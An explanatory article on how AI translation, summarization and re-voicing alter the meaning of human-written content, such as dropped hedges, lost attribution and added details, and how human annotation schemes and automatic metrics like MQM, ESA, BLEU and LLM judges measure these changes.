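# How AI translation, summarization and re-voicing change the meaning of human-authored content, and how the change is measured

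## What can change when an AI system passes on a text

AI systems translate news articles, summarize studies and speak people's words in languages those people do not know. A relay is any step in which an AI system passes on content that a person wrote or said, in another language, length or medium. Most of the audience reads or hears only the relayed version. That version may differ from its source in the facts it contains, how firmly the author asserts them, or who the author appears to be. Meaning drift is any such difference, whether it arises in one step or builds up over several.

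### Three kinds of relay

Translation is the oldest way AI systems pass on a text. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, reports that Google's translation and search tools translate around 1 trillion words a month, have more than 1 billion users and cover almost 250 languages. Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical models, which relied on how often words and short phrases occur. It moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

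That change of machinery also changed the errors. The earlier neural systems were mostly encoder-decoders trained on sentences paired with their translations. One part of the network turned the source sentence into numbers, and another turned the numbers into a sentence in the target language. A large language model has instead learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To translate, it receives the source and an instruction and writes its output token by token, each choice depending on the source, the instruction and what it has already written. Nothing in this procedure ties an output word to a particular source word. The likeliest continuation is usually a good translation, but occasionally it is something the model learned from other text, and it reads just as smoothly. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*,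 describe the difference from inside Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Older systems tended to fail visibly, repeating a word over and over, while language models add fluent phrases that the company's quality-scoring software sometimes missed.

A language model summarizes an article by the same procedure, but with an instruction to write a short version. Some older summarizers copied whole sentences from the source, whereas a language model usually writes new ones. The best-known product is probably AI Overviews, the machine-written answers in Google's search results, which had over 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call*.

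Re-voicing puts a speaker's words into a synthetic voice, commonly in another language. YouTube's auto-dubbing feature translates a video's original audio and lays the result over the video, in 27 languages (YouTube, 2026). In December 2025, more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of auto-dubbed videos. A typical dubbing pipeline runs speech recognition, then translation, then speech synthesis, so an early mistake carries into the later steps. The synthetic voice can also introduce errors. In eight languages the system tries to reproduce the speaker's emotion and energy, according to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, and a pilot version matches the speaker's lips to the translated audio.

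### Ways a claim can change

An invented sentence can illustrate most of what can go wrong: "Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults." A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the central claim here is that the drug shortened fevers. "May have" is a hedge, a word or construction that limits the author's commitment to a claim. "Researchers said" is the attribution, which identifies whose claim it is. "In 212 adults" gives the scope, the people, places, times or conditions to which the claim is limited. The sentence also makes a second claim, about what the researchers said, which can be true even if the drug does nothing.

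Eight rewordings, also invented, each damage one part of it.

| Change | Relayed version | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Researchers said the drug shortened fevers in 212 adults. | Takes a possibility for a finding |
| Widened scope | Researchers said the drug may shorten fevers. | Takes 212 people for people in general |
| Lost attribution | The drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults. | Cannot tell whose judgment this is |
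| Wrong attribution | The manufacturer said the drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults. | Trusts or distrusts the wrong party |
| Omission | Researchers discussed a drug that 212 adults took. | Never learns the result |
| Addition | Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults by two days. | Believes a figure that nobody gave |
| Reversed polarity | Researchers said the drug may not have shortened fevers in 212 adults. | Leaves with the opposite impression |
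| Added hedge | Researchers said it is unclear whether the drug shortened fevers in 212 adults. | Thinks the researchers found less than they did |

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a dropped hedge in a paraphrase of a radiology report. The radiologist had offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra empty space behind the breastbone. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and presented the disease as the cause. A clinician relying on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that nobody had diagnosed.

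Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for a change in how certain a text sounds after a model rewrites it. If c is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is δ = c(rewritten) − c(source), and a model's distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. Since there is no reliable way to measure c directly, they asked another language model which of two texts sounded more certain. Across five models and single sentences from science and radiology, the average rate ranged from 30% to about 49%, and most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When asked to rewrite a finding for *The New York Times*, two of the models changed its certainty in about three quarters of cases, partly by using verbs common in science journalism, such as "discovered". People judging the same kind of pairs agreed with one another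 only weakly, so any single judgment is uncertain. The evidence that models tend to raise certainty is stronger than the evidence for the exact rates.

An AI system can also make a text's claims more cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise them to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, meaning it wrote that the claim as originally made did not hold or lacked proof. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The added qualifications nearly disappeared when the request was only to polish the paragraph. An AI coder counted these changes. Two alternative coders also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's revisions, but they agreed less on which claims it had retracted.

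Together, these two experiments suggest that language models have no inherent tendency to make a text more or less certain. Asking for a paraphrase or a news item tends to raise certainty, while asking for a text that can withstand criticism lowers it, more in some models than in others. Models can add small hedges even when told to preserve meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports a model changing "30%" to "roughly 30%", which makes the claim less precise and harder to refute.

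Widening the scope of a claim is called overgeneralization. A scoring prompt in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) defines it as making the content "too broad and less precise". An obvious example is dropping a qualifier such as "in 212 adults". A change of tense is harder to notice. Changing "shortened" to "shortens" turns a result about patients who have already taken the drug into a general claim about the drug.

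The same prompt has a separate entry for contradiction, where reversed polarity would normally belong. But the two versions of the fever sentence, "may have shortened" and "may not have shortened", can both be true, so a check for logical conflict alone would miss the reversal, even though they leave readers with opposite impressions.

Lost attribution has several names in the literature. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for marking errors in summaries of conversations, uses "viewpoint distortion" for a summary that presents what a speaker said as true. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call a similar error "claim laundering", as when "police said" disappears and the police account is stated as fact. They had three commercial models rewrite 2,000 news articles, once as summaries and once as stories told by an assigned narrator, and had models from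 the other two families judge each result. Claim laundering was common in both forms but more frequent in the summaries. The comparison is slightly uneven because the judges could excuse a change in a story, but not in a summary, as natural for the narrator. Even so, the summaries often lost attributions, although a summary is expected to follow its source more closely than a story is. None of the summaries swapped the roles of perpetrator and victim.

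Additions are the hardest changes to classify. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, the English source begins "The acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation replaces "its" with "van Noord-Korea" (North Korea's). Human translators deliberately add such details, for example by spelling out an acronym or naming a country that foreign readers might not guess. The addition helps if the surrounding text makes clear whose program it is. Otherwise the addition is a guess, which can cause offence in a diplomatic text. Output content that the source does not support is called hallucination. It ranges from long inventions to a couple of plausible words, which Vasileva and Sim found the most difficult to detect.

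### Faithfulness and factuality

"North Korea's" might still be correct, so a relayed text can be tested separately for faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, counts an output as unfaithful if any part of it lacks support in the source. It has a category, "factual hallucinations", for content that a reader could confirm from general knowledge but could not infer from the source.

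Suppose the fever trial really had 122 adults, but the author swapped the first two digits and wrote 212. A translation that keeps "212" is faithful to the text but repeats its error. Changing the number to "122" makes the translation accurate but unfaithful, and hides the mistake from readers. The correction helps someone who wants to learn about the drug, but it misleads someone who wants to know how careful the author was or who plans to quote the article.

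Language models mostly relay false information in their input, at least in the experiment reported in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave nine models short records about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to write the contents as ordinary sentences. Some records were true, and in others the experimenters had swapped in the wrong person, place or date. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the record, sentences based on false records scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by about 0.01.

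In exceptional cases, a model corrects or disputes the data it was given. When a record put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. When another record gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the model rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born. Readers can see from this objection that something is wrong with the data, but they can't tell from the output that the battle date was changed. A model that silently corrects data from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

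Liao and colleagues counted retractions in AI rewrites of paragraphs from papers. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and judged that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations. These changes depart from the paragraph the model received, so they count as drift, but many are improvements given the evidence. The students found that most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new.

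### When something has to change

Often there is no perfect relay from which to measure drift, partly because of hedges. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that ordinary concepts have vague boundaries, so membership in a category is a matter of degree, and that hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. In 2010, Bruce Fraser treated hedges as a way for speakers to adjust their commitment to a statement. Neither account gives "may" or "probably" a fixed value that a translator could preserve.

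For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for the confidence that various phrasings conveyed. The average range was 39% to 61% for English speakers and 47% to 69% for Italian speakers. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrasings, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. Each language had only seven to ten usable annotators, and the phrasings were not matched translations, because a model had generated them separately for each language. The differences are still large enough to suggest that a dictionary equivalent of "may have" can convey a different degree of confidence.

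The difficulty is sharper in the many languages with evidential markers, which are endings or particles that show how the speaker knows something. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on machine translation for 1,600 languages, includes direct, reported and inferred evidence among the grammatical features it used to build its text collection. In Turkish, a well-studied case, *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* both translate into English as "Ahmet saw Ali". The first verb's past ending, which linguists write as -DI, suggests that the speaker was there. The second verb's ending, -mIş, suggests that the speaker heard about it or worked it out.

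A translator working into English can drop the difference or add a word such as "reportedly" or "apparently". But -mIş covers both hearsay and inference, so either word may be more specific than the Turkish. The problem is worse in the other direction. English does not require a writer to say how they know that Ahmet saw Ali, but a translator working into Turkish has to choose a past ending, and that choice hints at how the writer knows, even though the writer never said.

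The choice of ending in Turkish seems to express how far the speaker trusts the source, as well as how the news arrived. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) had 75 native speakers complete sentences about events they had only learned of from somebody else. When the source was trustworthy, such as a text message from the municipality, 48.5% of the completions had -DI, the ending normally used for witnessed events. When the source was a doubtful one, such as a neighbour, the share fell to 36.5%. Ten language models given a similar task were erratic. A translator who wants the right ending therefore needs to know what the author thought of the source, and the English text may not contain that.

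Some losses of this type are avoidable. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) looked at pairs of English sentences that a system had translated into the same German sentence, often because a tense distinction had disappeared, and argued that a translator can in principle choose wording that keeps the two apart. The proposed method favours translations from which a reader could recover the original sentence. Adding words to preserve information may change the emphasis, however, since "reportedly" is more noticeable in English than a routine verb ending is in Turkish.

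A summary has to leave things out, and Park and colleagues argue that every retelling both drops material and adds some. They therefore count an omission as a distortion only when it removes more substantive content than the length requires. Copying the author's sentences doesn't prevent distortion. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes summaries built from source sentences in which a word such as "that" refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. Some of these summaries can mislead readers even though they pass the usual test of entailment, which checks whether the summary must be true if the source is true.

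A model can obscure who acted without stating anything false, as one of the stories that Park and colleagues collected shows. The news article reported that a man had persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the model's version, the two talk and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This doesn't contradict the article, but it no longer presents the man as the one who acted. At least one judge saw a distortion of responsibility in 34% of the 562 stories in which a claim-by-claim check found no contradiction. Both judges saw a distortion in 27 of those stories, or about 5%, which is the safer figure.

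The more useful test is what a reader would conclude. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, classifies an error as major rather than minor if someone relying on the translation alone "would be materially misled". The same test works for omissions, though the result depends on who is reading. If the fever sentence is cut to the headline "Drug may have shortened fevers, researchers say", someone skimming the news loses very little, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug no longer knows that the evidence comes from 212 adults.

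## How people mark and score errors of meaning

Professional translators who evaluate machine translation usually mark the errors first and then give a score. The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. MQM lists many error types, and each user picks the relevant ones. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard version for research and tested it on entries to the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual competition.

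### Scoring a translation with MQM

The annotator reads the source and the translation of a whole document, divided into segments of about a sentence, and highlights every error. The annotator gives each highlighted span a category, such as "accuracy/mistranslation" or "style/awkward", and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral error is a matter of taste. If a segment has more than five errors, the annotator marks the five worst. If it is too garbled to mark individual errors, the annotator labels the whole segment a "non-translation". Each mark then deducts a fixed number of points.

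| Severity | Type of error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | Any other | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Any other | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of these points, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. Recent WMT campaigns have dropped the upper limit because their segments are longer, according to Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*.

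Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings while still distinguishing between the systems. The weight is not an estimate of how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one does. Some MQM users add a "critical" level worth 10 points, as in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024).

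Suppose two systems translate a paragraph containing the sentence about the fever drug. The first translation reads well but leaves out "may", which is a major error, so it loses 5 points. The second keeps "may" but has five clumsy phrases, each a minor error, and loses 1 point for each. The two translations get the same score, although only the first turns a possibility into a finding. If the annotator considers the missing "may" a minor error, the first translation loses only 1 point and scores much better than the second.

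Over a whole test set, MQM totals mostly reflect errors of meaning. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, accuracy errors made up about 62% of the points against machine translations. But most of those points came from mistranslated words and phrases, so a system could regularly drop hedges without much effect on its total.

One remedy is to score meaning and style separately. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 professional linguists to rate the accuracy and fluency of eight English–Russian translations, one of them by a human. The human translation came first for fluency but only third for accuracy. The linguists also rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Segments averaged 1.56 errors of meaning, with a mean severity of 3.89, and 3.00 errors of form, with a mean severity of 2.74. Multiplying the number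 of errors by their mean severity gives about 6 points per segment for meaning and 8 for form, so a single total can depend more on form than on meaning, even with a finer severity scale.

### Error Span Annotation and the change at WMT

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents ESA, a cheaper method designed for translators and bilingual speakers with no MQM training. The annotator highlights each problem and labels it minor or major, but doesn't assign it a category. Omitted text can't be highlighted, so the annotator marks a "missing" tag. The annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with all the marks in view, where 0 means no meaning survives, 33 means some does, 66 means most does, and 100 means the meaning and grammar are perfect.

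Annotators choose this score themselves because a sum of errors can mislead. A segment with two major errors loses 10 points under MQM, and the same text pasted twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. A sum can also count one mistake twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data. The right verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake. An ESA annotator can lower the score by as much as they think a missing "may" deserves, but the final score doesn't show how much that error counted.

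*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that WMT's annotators used MQM for two language pairs in 2025 and ESA for the rest. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks minor and major errors in each, and scores each in steps of five points. Written descriptions define 85 to 100 as complete transfer of meaning, for instance, and 45 to 60 as conveying the main ideas with noticeable inaccuracies or omissions.

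In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 97 English segments, each with nine machine translations and one human translation into Japanese. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. When they saw three instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Showing a stronger translation alongside the others lowered their scores by only about half a point. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend showing three at a time.

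But the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The experiment is good evidence that comparison makes scoring faster and more consistent, but not that it helps people catch more errors. Comparison probably helps people notice a dropped hedge when one translation keeps "may" and another omits it, but it can't help when all three omit it.

WMT also runs a task in which software looks for the errors. WMT converts the software's marks into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The translation with the five clumsy phrases loses 12.5 points and the one with the missing "may" loses 10, so the translation that changes the meaning gets the better score.

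### Where a lost hedge or attribution is recorded

ESA has no error categories. Freitag and colleagues' results include no category for hedges or attribution, and Popov and colleagues' ten named categories don't include one either. An MQM annotator who notices the missing "may" would probably file it under omission or mistranslation, together with missing names and wrong nouns. Anyone who later wants to count the hedges a system drops has to reread the marked passages. Adding a category would lengthen MQM's full list, which already has about 200 subcategories. Popov and colleagues argue that the list's length forces annotators into arbitrary choices.

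The definitions of severity also leave room for disagreement. Under WMT's 2026 definitions, a minor error does not affect the "core message", while a major one "misrepresents the source". If a translation drops "researchers said", one annotator could reasonably mark the error as minor because the core message about the drug survives, and another could mark it as major because the translation misrepresents who made the claim.

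The rule for additions is clearer. Annotators using contrastive ESA must mark unsupported extra text as a major error. Applied literally, this rule could penalize the Dutch translation that spelled out "North Korea's" as heavily as one that invents a number. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, human translators lost more than twice as many points for additions as the machines did.

Some schemes for marking errors in summaries are more specific. DIAL-SUMMER, for example, has a category for lost attribution, called "viewpoint distortion". Most collections of judged summaries, however, record much less detail.

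### Judging whether a summary is faithful

An annotator can label a whole summary, each sentence, or the exact words that the source does not support. The label can be binary (faithful or not) or graded on a scale such as 1 to 5. A graded label can distinguish a slightly wrong date from an invented event, and marking the exact words shows where the problem is. But most benchmarks have one binary label per summary, and researchers who pool older datasets often convert finer labels into that form.

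By the strict definition of faithfulness, a summary should fail if any sentence in it is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) tested whether the labels for whole summaries follow this rule. If a summary has three sentences and only the last is wrong, the sentence labels are 1, 1 and 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary fails. Someone who judges by general impression is closer to the mean, 0.67, and may pass it.

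The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models judge every sentence in four collections with 563 to 20,000 summaries each. They checked whether the minimum or the mean of a summary's sentence judgments correlated better with the label for the whole summary. On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean correlated better for all five models. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, it correlated better for three of the five. For the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the correlation on AggreFact-Other was 0.24 with the mean and 0.19 with the minimum.

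Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, since a single false alarm changes the minimum far more than the mean. To check this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand. The models disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of the sentences, depending on the model and collection, which was too few for false alarms to explain the result. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how common the bias is. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

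More direct evidence comes from summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each collection and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. The errors included overstatement, wrong attribution, invented details and swapped names.

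HaluEval is weaker evidence about human judgment than the other collections. Its summarization examples pair a news site's own summary with a version that ChatGPT altered, so the label mostly reflects how the text was made. Many of its errors were also scraps of web page text left in the originals. AggreFact-Other provides stronger evidence because the reviewer confirmed 22 of its 28 flagged sentences. The samples are small, but they show that a "faithful" label does not guarantee that every sentence is right.

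### How far annotators agree

Because nobody has a perfect list of the errors in a text, researchers use agreement between annotators as a sign of the annotations' quality. For yes-or-no labels, a common measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and e is the share expected by chance. If each annotator calls 90% of summaries faithful, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 88%, κ is only 0.33.

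Character F1 measures how much the errors highlighted by two annotators overlap. It is twice the number of characters both highlighted, divided by the sum of the numbers each highlighted. If one annotator highlights "shortened" (9 characters) and another highlights "drug shortened" (14 characters), they share 9 characters, so F1 is 18/23, or 0.78. Shared characters count half if the annotators disagree about severity, which would lower F1 to 0.39 in this example. For overall scores, pairwise ranking agreement measures how often two annotators agree that one translation is better than, worse than or equal to another.

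Agreement on specific errors is low. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, the same person marked an overlapping error only 29% of the time. These annotators also found 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's original MQM annotators had found 3.37 in the same translations. As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM annotators marked the nonsense 76% of the time and ESA annotators 56%, although the ESA annotators usually lowered the score.

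Time and skill seem to matter more than the choice of scheme. Popov and colleagues' linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment and found 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. The linguists caught 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had caught only 21% of the errors the linguists marked. The linguists also found about eight times as many major errors. A third group, which used ESA much as WMT did but took about two and a half minutes per segment, found 3.34 errors per segment. No group tried both schemes, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the people and the method.

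### What a second look recovers

One way to catch errors that a first pass misses is to make a second. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (October 2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators review existing MQM marks on news translations. These covered 247 segments from Chinese into English and 100 from English into German, each translated by 13 or more systems. The reviewers could delete, change or add marks. Some reviewed their own earlier marks and others reviewed a colleague's or a program's, but none of them knew whose marks they had.

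| Whose marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81% / 83% | 8% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 30% / 41% |
| A colleague's | 62% / 67% | 13% / 12% | 25% / 21% | 59% / 55% |
| A program's | 48% / 48% | 23% / 28% | 29% / 25% | 174% / 202% |

The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German, both as a percentage of the errors already marked. Even people who reviewed their own work marked 30% to 41% more errors, so they were able to find much of what they had first missed. The programs had marked far fewer errors to begin with, which partly explains the large additions in the last row.

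Riley and colleagues tested whether the marks added in a second pass were real errors or annotators' mistakes by comparing annotations from groups with no members in common. When both groups' annotations had gone through a second pass, character F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Pairwise ranking agreement also rose, from 0.53 to 0.57 and from 0.57 to 0.66 respectively. These increases suggest that many of the added errors were real, but the overlap between the groups' marks was still far from complete.

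Reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. In one document per language pair, the experimenters added false major-error marks to words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these false marks unchanged in the Chinese–English document and 25% in the English–German one. Most reviewers kept few of them, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%.

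## Automatic measures and what they miss

Careful human annotation can take several minutes per segment, so developers who compare thousands of translations or summaries rely mostly on automatic measures, which reduce the comparison of two texts to a number. Whether that number changes when a translation or summary drops the word "may" depends on how the measure works.

### Counting shared words

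The oldest measures compare an output with a reference, usually a translation or summary that a person wrote. ROUGE, the traditional choice for summaries, counts the words the two texts share. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1, precision (P) is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. The combined score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

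BLEU, the traditional measure for translations, also counts sequences of two, three and four words. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, then BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4). The factor B lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r words, then B = e^(1 − r/c) when c < r, and B = 1 otherwise.

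The reference is the 11-word fever sentence, "Researchers said the drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults." The table compares two rewordings, one that turns the possibility into a finding and one that keeps the meaning.

| Rewording | Words | Shared words | P | R | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers said the drug has shortened fevers in 212 adults | 10 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.595 |
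| According to the researchers, fevers in 212 adults may have been shorter on the drug | 15 | 9 | 0.600 | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.229 |

Both measures give the higher score to the sentence that drops the hedge. The harmless sentence has a lower ROUGE score because it is longer, and its BLEU score falls further because the new word order breaks up the matching word sequences. Dropping a hedge also affects the score less in a longer text. If the reference has 300 words, losing one "may" lowers recall by a third of a percentage point.

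Later measures penalize paraphrase less. One called chrF compares sequences of characters, so "shorter" gets partial credit for resembling "shortened". BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare numerical representations of words, taken from a language model, and give credit for similar meanings. But these measures can also score "has" as a near match for "may have".

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

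A learned metric is a neural network that predicts the score a person would give. COMET-22 converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers and calculates a score from them. Its developers trained it to match human ratings from earlier WMT campaigns, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. A related metric, CometKiwi, does quality estimation, which means it scores a translation from the source and the output alone.

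MetricX-25, Google's entry to the 2025 task, is based on the language model Gemma 3 12B. Its developers trained it first on people's overall ratings, then on a mix of overall ratings and MQM scores, with a label indicating which scale to predict.

A metric trained to imitate human scores can also reproduce the annotators' oversights. If annotators regularly miss dropped hedges, the training data contains good scores for translations that omit them.

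### Checking whether the source supports the output

Entailment classifiers address faithfulness more directly. Given two texts, a classifier estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, used two such measures, SummaC and AlignScore, as baselines for scoring summaries. They computed SummaC as the average of 1 − P(contradiction) over the summary's sentences, and AlignScore as the probability that the source entails the summary.

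Changing "the drug may have shortened fevers" to "the drug shortened fevers" strengthens the claim without contradicting the original. A measure that penalizes only contradiction can therefore give the stronger claim a full score, while an entailment test should reject it.

Even a perfect test of whether the source entails the output misses claims that have been weakened or have lost detail. Suppose the source says that the drug shortened fevers in 212 adults. A summary saying that it may have shortened fevers passes, because it must be true if the source is. A headline that leaves out the 212 adults passes for the same reason. Testing whether the output also entails the source would catch both changes. A translation should pass both tests, but a summary can't pass the second, because everything it leaves out would count as an error.

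Attribution is a harder case. Strictly, "researchers said the drug worked" does not entail "the drug worked", since researchers can be wrong. But classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, who often take reported statements at face value. A developer therefore has to test whether a particular classifier detects when "researchers said" has been dropped.

A long sentence can contain both correct and incorrect claims, so another method splits the text into small claims and checks each one. FActScore does this for biographies and calculates the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, which measures factuality. Checking the claims against the source text instead measures faithfulness.

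Splitting a sentence into claims can discard information a reader needs, such as who made a statement. Take the rewording "The manufacturer said the drug may have shortened fevers in 212 adults," which names the wrong speaker. A language model asked for its claims may return "The drug may have shortened fevers" and "212 adults took the drug." The source supports both, so the rewording scores 2/2 despite the error. Treating "the manufacturer said that the drug may have shortened fevers" as one claim avoids this. Averaging is also a problem because a summary with nine supported claims and one invented one scores 0.9, although it is unfaithful by the strict definition.

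Katwe and colleagues' own measure, the Composite Hallucination Index, compares names (E), relations (R) and quantities (Q) separately. A relation is a triple of subject, verb and object, such as "drug, shortened, fevers". The index is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 / (1/E + 1/R + 1/Q), so one low score lowers it more than it would an ordinary average. This helps catch a summary that names the right companies in a takeover but invents the price. But none of the three scores covers hedges or attribution. The matching also allows numbers to differ by up to 5% to account for rounding, so "220 adults" would match "212 adults".

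The index's ranking of 16 summarization systems on SummEval, a collection of human-scored news summaries, correlated more closely with the human ranking than ROUGE's did (0.66 against 0.53). With only 16 systems, that difference is weak evidence that the index is better.

Other measures use question answering. Software generates questions about the summary, answers each from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. The question "What did the drug shorten?" yields "fevers" from both texts even if the summary omits the source's hedge. "Is it certain that the drug shortened fevers?" and "Who said so?" would reveal a missing hedge or attribution, but only if the software generates those questions.

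### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the output of other systems. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe one they built for WMT's 2026 evaluation task. Their prompt has GPT-5.4 score up to 20 segments at a time and does not ask it to name the errors or justify the scores. They chose the prompt partly by testing how well its scores separated good from bad translations in older WMT data. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good translation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

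This design is inexpensive, but a user who sees a score of 80 cannot tell whether the model deducted points for a missing "may" or for a clumsy phrase. Asking the model a narrower question gives a more useful answer. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), an experiment on negation, used GPT-5.6-Terra to label the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated, then compared the label with the source. It used COMET only for general quality, because earlier work had found that such metrics often misjudge whether a translation keeps a "not". By the LLM judge's labels, the translation models usually preserved negation, though slightly less often than they preserved affirmative statements.

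The wording of the question still matters. The main clause of "Researchers said the drug may not have shortened fevers" is "Researchers said", which is affirmative, so a judge that takes the question literally would miss the reversal.

### Counting hedges and translating back

The simplest direct test for hedges uses a word list. Software counts words such as "may", "suggests" and "probably" in the source and the output, usually per 100 words, and subtracts one rate from the other. The fever sentence has one hedge in 11 words, or about 9 per 100, and the version with "has shortened" has none.

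A count can't show which claim a hedge belongs to. "Researchers may have said the drug shortened fevers in 212 adults" still contains one "may", but the doubt is now about what the researchers said. "May" can also express permission. For translations, the software needs a list of hedging words in each language, and such lists miss verb endings such as the Turkish -mIş. Counts are therefore better for detecting a general shift across many texts than for judging a single sentence.

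Round-trip translation is popular with people who can't read the target language. They translate the text into that language, translate the result back and compare it with the original. The comparison measures the combined effect of both translations, but readers of the target language see only the first.

Translating a text back into its original language can hide an error. The German version of the burrata sentence uses a verb for entering data, but the system may well translate that verb back as "entered", and the English sentence then looks perfect. A language model can also repair an odd phrase on the way back by replacing it with what English writers usually say.

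The return step can also create an error. A translator might correctly render "Ahmet reportedly saw Ali" as *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*. If the return translation is "Ahmet saw Ali", the hedge seems lost, even though the Turkish sentence contains it. A round trip therefore can't confirm that a translation is right, and when the result is bad, it doesn't show which of the two steps caused the error.

### Agreement with human scores

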